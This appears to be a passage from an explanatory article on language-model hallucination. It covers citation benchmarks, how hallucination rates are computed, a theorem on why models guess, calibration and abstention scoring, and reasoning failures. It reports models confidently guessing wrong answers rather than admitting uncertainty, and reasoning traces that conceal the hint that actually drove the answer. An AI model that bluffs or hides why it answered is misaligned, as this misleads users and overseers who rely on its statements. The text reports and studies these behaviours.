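Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, with nearly all of the improvement in research and medicine. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law.

Hallucinations here include true claims with the wrong source, so these numbers do not mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote without search was false. The questions were also hard by design, and a model without search had to produce its citations from memory, which few people could do. The rates are also about a year old. GPT-5.2 hallucinated less often than GPT-5 (58.8% against 71.8%, both without search or extended reasoning), and invented references have become rarer with each generation of models, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably have lower rates.

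### Why search fixes references more than content

Fan and colleagues report that, for the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, a fall of about four-fifths. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell by about two-thirds, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

A claim that cites a nonexistent source also counts as unsupported, so subtracting the reference failures from the total rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them. For Opus 4.5, these made up about 45% of claims without search (84.0 − 38.6) and 23% with it (29.6 − 7.0). For GPT-5.2-thinking, they made up 47% without search and 46% with it, even though search gave the model real papers to cite.

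The likely reason is that search results already contain real titles and web addresses, so a model can copy a correct reference without opening the page. To support a detailed claim, it has to open the source, find the right passage and report it accurately. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models in this test could not open from the links they found. Encyclopaedia pages are easier to open. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Claude's claims were better supported. A specialist might well prefer the research papers, however.

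They suggest a similar explanation for the failures without search. A paper's title appears in many places on the web, including other papers' reference lists, while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself, so a model gets many more chances to learn the title. In programming, too, the models invented functions more often than packages.

Answers can become more accurate while the sources they link to support them less. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. The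 Decoder notes that Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which also makes mistakes. Google said the study had serious flaws, including errors in SimpleQA.

In the three fields with citations, HalluHard's hallucination rates rose in later turns of the conversation. Depending on the model and the field, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own mistakes, and continues from there. In programming the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. A request to build a whole program leaves more room for invention than a request to fix one function.

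Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. The models declined more often when an artwork or research paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Obscure things therefore seem riskier than nonexistent ones, perhaps because a model that has seen a little about something has some chance of guessing right.

### Short questions without search

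The most widely quoted hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks difficult factual questions that models must answer from memory. A language model generated the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* page). Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

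The company reports two rates with different denominators:

accuracy = 100 × correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = 100 × incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers correct. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 right and 43 not right, and 86% of those 43 is 37:

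(100% − 57%) × 0.86 ≈ 37% of all questions answered wrongly

It gave a partial answer or declined on the remaining 6% or so. The share of wrong answers is still large, but far below 86%.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, accuracy and hallucination rate could not add up to more than 100%, but the same passage gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, a total of 142%.

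Because the denominator includes only questions the model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. A model that gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a rate of 25 out of 50, or 50%. If a newer version learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions and nothing else changes, it still gives 25 wrong answers, but now out of 30, so its rate rises to 83%. A model that declined every question would be useless but have a rate of 0%.

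Real results show part of this effect. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate corresponds to fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Right answers increased by about the same amount. In July, Artificial Analysis had found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5, which was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%.

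Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. On 1 November 2026, the highest net score on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, since v1.1 is harder and most models score lower on it.

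That page gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, the second lowest, behind Gemini 4 Argon's 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The page's summary does not list Carbon's accuracy, but a little algebra recovers it. If *a* is the percentage Carbon got right, then

*a* − 0.11 × (100 − *a*) = 54

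which gives *a* ≈ 59%, with wrong answers on slightly under 5% of all questions. Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers but gave over four times as many wrong ones. The most accurate model has since changed: Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy.

The press article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes a rate of 4.2% for Carbon to Artificial Analysis data from 7 November, but Artificial Analysis itself reported 11% six days earlier. Voss may have mistakenly used Argon's rate, or wrong answers as a share of all questions, which for Carbon would be close to 4.2%. The results may also have changed in those six days. Unless Artificial Analysis confirms the lower number, 11% is the better figure to use. It is a share of the responses that were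 not correct, whereas Voss treats 4.2% as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions in general.

### Comparing rates from different tests

Summarising produces much lower rates. The company Vectara has models summarise documents and reports the share of summaries containing something the document does not support. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that model's result from October 2025, and Voss gives 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2026. GPT-5.4's 7% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 86% on AA-Omniscience, because the two tests give the models different tasks, count different errors and divide by different totals.

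| Test | Task | What counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a supplied document | A summary with unsupported content | All summaries |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer a short question from memory | An incorrect answer | Responses that were not correct |
| HalluHard: law, research, medicine | Write long answers with citations | A claim with a missing or unsupportive source | Claims checked |
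| HalluHard: programming | Write code | An answer with at least one invented package, import or function | All answers |

HalluHard's overall average even mixes two denominators, because it combines shares of claims with shares of answers.

The choice between claims and answers makes a large difference. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are hallucinations and that a research answer contains 20 claims. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

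1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the true share lower, but the same model could still score 5% on one test and more than half on another, with both figures accurate. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, is stricter still. It gives no credit to a document that contains one material hallucination, meaning one that matters to the work, even if the document meets every other requirement. This seems a sensible rule for a document that somebody will file in court.

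Even with the same denominator, the tests would not be comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In a summarising test, all the facts the model needs are in the document. On AA-Omniscience it has to recall them, and on HalluHard it also has to cite sources for them. Fan and colleagues note that models from the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, also without web search, GPT-5-thinking's rate was 64.8%. Both tests require long answers and check individual claims, so most of the gap must come from HalluHard's more obscure subjects and its requirement to cite sources.

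A new model may improve more on one task than on another. Google DeepMind (2025) uses a set of tests called FACTS, which has separate scores for answers from a supplied document, answers from memory, answers using search and answers about images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on the search questions but by 35% on the memory questions. A company that wants a model to summarise its contracts would learn more from the results for supplied documents than from either of these numbers.

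## Why models guess, and whether their confidence can be used

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, even though it had been told to answer only if it knew. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that grew out of the 2025 preprint containing the birthday example. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements nearly unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to judge their models usually score a guess higher than "I don't know".

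### Calibration

Suppose a weather forecaster makes ten forecasts. On five days she gives an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on four of them. On the other five she gives 40%, and it rains on two. Her forecasts are calibrated, because at each level of confidence it rained as often as she said it would. If it had rained on only two of the five 80% days, she would have been overconfident at that level. (Ten days are too few to judge a real forecaster, who might just have been lucky.)

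Calibration is different from knowledge. It rained on six of the ten days, so a colleague who said "60%" every morning would also have been calibrated, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella. In a more extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% as its confidence has no calibration error.

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it computes for a piece of text, the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is, or the share of its answers that agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. These can differ a lot for the same model. Kalai and colleagues' theory is about the computed probabilities.

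Pretraining pushes those probabilities towards calibration. Suppose a group of texts makes up 60% of the training material, but the model gives the group a total probability of 70%. Scaling the group's probabilities down a little would reduce the average penalty that training is designed to minimise. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty at the start of this rescaling equals the size of the gap, here 0.1. A simple adjustment can therefore reduce the penalty whenever there is a gap, so a well-trained model should have only a small gap.

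### From writing answers to judging them

Judging whether a statement is valid seems easier than writing a valid one. Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that a model will write errors if its probabilities do not separate valid statements from errors.

Suppose all the plausible texts of some kind consist of V valid ones and E errors, with "I don't know" counted as valid, and that the source of the training text contains no errors. A classifier has to sort a mix of these texts. Half come from that source and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. A language model can be used as the classifier by labelling a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "error" otherwise.

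The classifier may accept an error, but only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the deck, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears there.

The classifier may also reject valid texts. Suppose it rejects 30% of the valid cards. Valid cards are half the deck, so this adds 15 percentage points to the classification error. It also means that 30% of the source's output is texts to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/E. If the model is calibrated, it also writes such low-probability texts about 30% of the time. At most V of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so together they make up at most V/E of the model's output, which is very little. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, again about twice the 15 points.

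Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the theorem:

generative error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Here δ is the calibration gap, the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often the source does.

A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. If the training text never mentioned somebody's birthday and the model has to give a date, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every card, including the valid half, so its error is 50%. Doubling that gives 100%, from which we subtract V/E, which is 1/364 or 0.27%, and δ, which is zero because no date lies above the threshold. By the theorem, then, the model's dates will be wrong at least 99.73% of the time. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365,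 which is also 99.73%.

Missing data is only one reason classification can fail. Kalai and colleagues also consider an older type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both versions are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Current models have a milder form of this problem when they count the letters in a word, because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

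### Facts that appear once

To apply the theorem to birthdays in general, we need to know how many the model has never seen. Nobody can list the missing ones, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. If a training example picked at random had been the last to arrive, it would have been new only if no other example matched it. The share of examples that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

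Suppose the training text contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary that one newspaper published. The rest are repeats, many of them about celebrities. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be about birthdays the model has never seen. If somebody asks it about the same mix of people, a calibrated model that has had only pretraining will be wrong on at least about 20% of the questions. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

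error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off mentions, N is the number of mentions, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". With 100 million mentions, the corrections take off about 0.5 and 1.5 points, which leaves 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million mentions the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%, so "about 20%" is a strict guarantee only for very large collections.

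A calibrated model can come close to this limit. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes one that memorises every birthday it has seen. For other birthdays, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The proof that no training method can do much better uses the fact that training cannot depend on birthdays missing from the training text, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training ended.

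This argument needs several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so that knowing some birthdays does not help with others.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- The questions come from the same mix as the training text.
- The model is calibrated.

Real questions seldom meet all of these conditions. For example, a person's name may indicate their nationality, so a model could guess nationalities much more accurately than birthdays. But Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or when there are many ways to state a fact.

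The share of one-off facts also sets only a minimum error rate. That share is close to zero for country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It should also be low for the titles of books and articles, since many web pages repeat them, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A system that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, whatever the share of one-off facts. This is consistent with the theorem because the system is extremely badly calibrated. If "I don't know" makes up 1% of answers in the source and 100% of the system's answers, δ is 99 percentage points and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The model would learn to give that answer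 about as often as it appears in the text, but a writer who admits ignorance is reporting a gap in their own knowledge, which the model may not share.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to train many times. Their simplest model generated each item from the previous one and was trained on 10,000 statements about films. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once in training from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the share of one-off facts because calibration also got worse, which the theorem allows for.

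They then trained four older language models on invented biographies. Towards the end of one run, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. This made the model overconfident about those biographies and cut its false statements by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Accuracy improved slightly more with ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and repetition at the start cut them by only 8–10%. The experiments support the link between calibration and error, but the models were tiny by current standards, and the effect of repetition depended on the type of model.

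### What the theorem implies for finished products

The theorem's inequality holds for any model, but it forces a high error rate only when the calibration gap is small. Post-training can widen that gap, so the theorem does not show that chatbots have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that has stopped hallucinating should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A chatbot can also search the web for a birthday missing from its training text, or decline to answer.

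Results for real models support this. When Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly and declined 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined 63.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a more recent example. Models can evidently learn to decline questions, so pretraining alone does not explain why many still guess.

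### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, the most common measure, by 20.6% to 16.0%. o4-mini also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, but accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an "I don't know". If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would have a net score of about −5, compared with −56 for o4-mini.

Students face the same choice in an exam. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and its confidence is calibrated. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score from answering is

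0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × L

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Answer | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Answer | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Say "I don't know" | 75% |

The last column is L/(1 + L), the confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. With no penalty, even a model that is 1% sure should guess. A test can also discourage guessing without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

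Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could score higher than an honest refusal. The survey dates from mid-2025, before Artificial Analysis introduced its net score, which sets L at 1.

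Developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, so this scoring plausibly encourages guessing, though the survey does not show by how much. Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for any answer that was correct or openly uncertain and 0 for a wrong one. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous value, because the model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

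### Stating the scoring rule in the question

A model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty it does not know about. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model that uses its confidence well should guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain more as the penalty rises.

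A February 2026 study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one, and if not, the model abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With check | Accuracy, rule stated | With check | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | With check |
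|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But GPT-5's net score, which is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and many users would accept a 7-point drop in accuracy for that reduction in errors.

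When the question stated the rule, the check no longer lowered any model's score. For plain accuracy, this was partly by design. The stated rule was never to abstain, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The results with a stated penalty are more informative, because the check could still lead to abstention. In that setting, it helped all four models. Stating the penalty also helped on its own. Without the check, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told that it would lose a point for a wrong answer.

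All four models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use in that respect, and it could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. A good score on a test that states the rule shows that a model can be careful when told to, but not how careful it is when a user just asks a question.

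A model may also abstain more for reasons that have little to do with the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with the same kind of rule. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when under the rule they should have abstained more.

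Perhaps the models could not estimate well how likely they were to be correct. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. These models were much smaller than the four in the *Nature* article, which did respond to the threshold. But Moon's summary of earlier work suggests that larger models respond only partly. In one study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

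### Asking a model how sure it is

A user can also ask a model for its confidence as a percentage and use that to decide what to do with the answer. This works only if the percentages match how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave 88% confidence in their answers, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

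Comparing different tests cannot show whether difficulty causes this, because logic problems differ from science questions in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, but guessing within one year is nearly hopeless for someone young. US life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the true probability that each guess was right by adding up the chances for the ages within the range.

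With a range of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the chance of success, but by too little. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. It appears whenever confidence is a noisy guide to difficulty, because confidence stays too close to the middle.

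The averages combine results from two kinds of model that differed greatly. Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were ordinary chat models.

| On LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
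| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The weather forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain on five days, and saw rain on only two of them, would have a gap of 40 points on half her forecasts and none on the rest, so her error would be 20 points. The lowest error on LifeEval was 2.5 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest was 26.7, for Claude Haiku 3.

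On this evidence, a reasoning model's stated confidence is good enough to show which of its answers are less likely to be correct. LifeEval may overstate this ability, however, because the difficulty is visible in the question, where a range of one year is clearly harder than a range of 20. A question about an obscure person's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date. The life tables may also have been in the training text, as Michael and colleagues note. Across all the tests, they left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", a common way to express doubt in conversation, because their scoring could not handle them.

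### Measuring agreement among answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 Apple paper by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, studies this method. The model generates the answers at a temperature of 1, and a second language model reduces each to a short standard form, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The most common answer becomes the prediction, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence. If seven out of ten samples mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

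Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on four sets of questions. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them for this. Among questions where 70% of a model's repeated answers agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

Their explanation resembles the argument about the slope of the penalty. Suppose a model gave its favoured answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time. Giving the answer slightly less probability would improve the model's predictions of text, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell, before writing the first word, roughly how likely it is to end up at each answer.

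The method should fail where that condition does not hold. A model that reasons step by step often cannot predict where its reasoning will lead, and the researchers found that such reasoning does break calibration. Post-training, which optimises something other than text prediction, also broke it. These findings are compatible with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval, because those results concerned the percentages that the models stated after reasoning, not agreement between samples.

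All the chatbots people use have had post-training, and many reason before answering. If seven out of ten samples from such a chatbot agree, the chance that the answer is right may be far from 70%. Agreement can still help to separate good answers from bad ones. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would have shown that it was guessing, and the check by Kalai and colleagues, which compared just two answers, removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors. In most of the remaining errors, GPT-5 judged the two answers consistent and the first was wrong. More samples would catch some of these but would take more computation, and they would not catch a popular misconception that the model repeats every time.

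Developers can correct a poorly calibrated signal by comparing it with results on questions whose answers they know. Moon did this with the probability that a small model gives when asked whether its own answer is correct. If past answers with a score of 90% were right only 60% of the time, software can treat a score of 90% as 60%. Moon then let the software, instead of the model, decide whether to show an answer, based on whether the score met a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the software showed 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, it showed 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, it showed 4%, of which 89% were right.

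The correction in that test was derived from the same mix of questions it was tested on. Moon also derived a correction from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. With that correction and a threshold of 75%, the software showed so many wrong answers that it scored worse than if it had shown no answers at all.

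## Reasoning that looks sound and is not

A model can have all the facts it needs to answer a question and still get it wrong, because it also has to combine them correctly. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A model's reasoning is unreliable when the argument it gives does not establish the answer, or when it reached the answer some other way.

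Suppose a recipe for four people uses 300 grams of flour, and a user asks how much to use for six. The right amount is 450 grams. The reasoning could fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "The recipe serves three, so each person needs 100 grams and six people need 600." | The arithmetic is fine, but the recipe serves four. |
| Invalid step | "Each person needs 75 grams. There are two extra people, so add 75 grams, which makes 375." | Two extra people need 150 grams. |
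| Right answer, bad argument | "Flour goes up in steps of 150 grams, so the next amount after 300 is 450." | The model made up the rule, which would also give 450 grams for five people. |
| Unreported cause | "Each person needs 75 grams, and 6 × 75 = 450." | The user had said that a friend uses 450 grams, and the model would have agreed with any number the friend used. |

A test that scores only final answers misses the last two failures. The made-up rule will fail when somebody cooks for five. The unreported cause is harder to notice because the written argument is sound. To find it, a tester has to change the friend's number and see whether the answer changes.

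Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The reasoning trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models date from early 2025, and rates for current models may differ.

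### Tempting wrong answers

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems with the names and numbers changed. They also added an irrelevant remark to some of the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers suspected that the models were imitating reasoning from their training text.

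Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the smaller drops, from changing only names and numbers, could be due to chance, and that the altered problems may have involved harder sums. Their reply does not explain the errors on the kiwi problem. The models in the study are now very old, but some models from late 2025 and early 2026 still made mistakes on similar trick problems.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA, which includes 500 everyday questions of this type. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the tempting wrong choice is to walk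 there without the tractor. DeepSeek V3.2 chose wrongly on 36.4% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2%, GPT-5.2 on 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6%. A few of the official answers are debatable, such as sending a theatre's projection operator a chat message during a show, when walking over to speak might do just as well.

The other part of TrapQA tests whether wrong answers come from missing knowledge. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it says that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model gets both names and must choose one without web search. Hu and colleagues also asked the model separately about the deciding fact, once for each scientist.

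| Model | Wrong, low reasoning | Wrong, high reasoning | Errors with both facts known, low | Errors with both facts known, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

The last two columns give the share of each model's errors where it had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but in many cases the model evidently had the facts and did not use them. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's error rates may be misleadingly low because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

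When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the errors almost disappeared. Six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. A user who has the relevant facts should therefore paste them into the prompt, even if the model could probably supply them.

Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training text override the condition in the question. "Special relativity" appears with "Einstein" so often that the words "did not" do not outweigh the association. They prove that this would happen in a simplified model of how a language model chooses, but the proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. A prompt that rules out Einstein ought to shift that balance, so the proof leaves most of the error unexplained.

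The results also contradict the simplest version of the idea, that models tend to name the more famous person. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and 13.5% of the others. Every other model and setting showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that links between a person and a particular prize, institution or field matter more than fame, but they could not check this without access to the training text.

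### Early mistakes and lasting doubt

Comparing a model's answers to a repeated question will not reveal a mistake it makes every time. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for signs of such mistakes in the reasoning trace. As a model writes, the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens show how unsure it is at each point. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the final answer would be wrong. They gave it the first 128 tokens of each trace, then longer and longer openings, and finally the whole trace.

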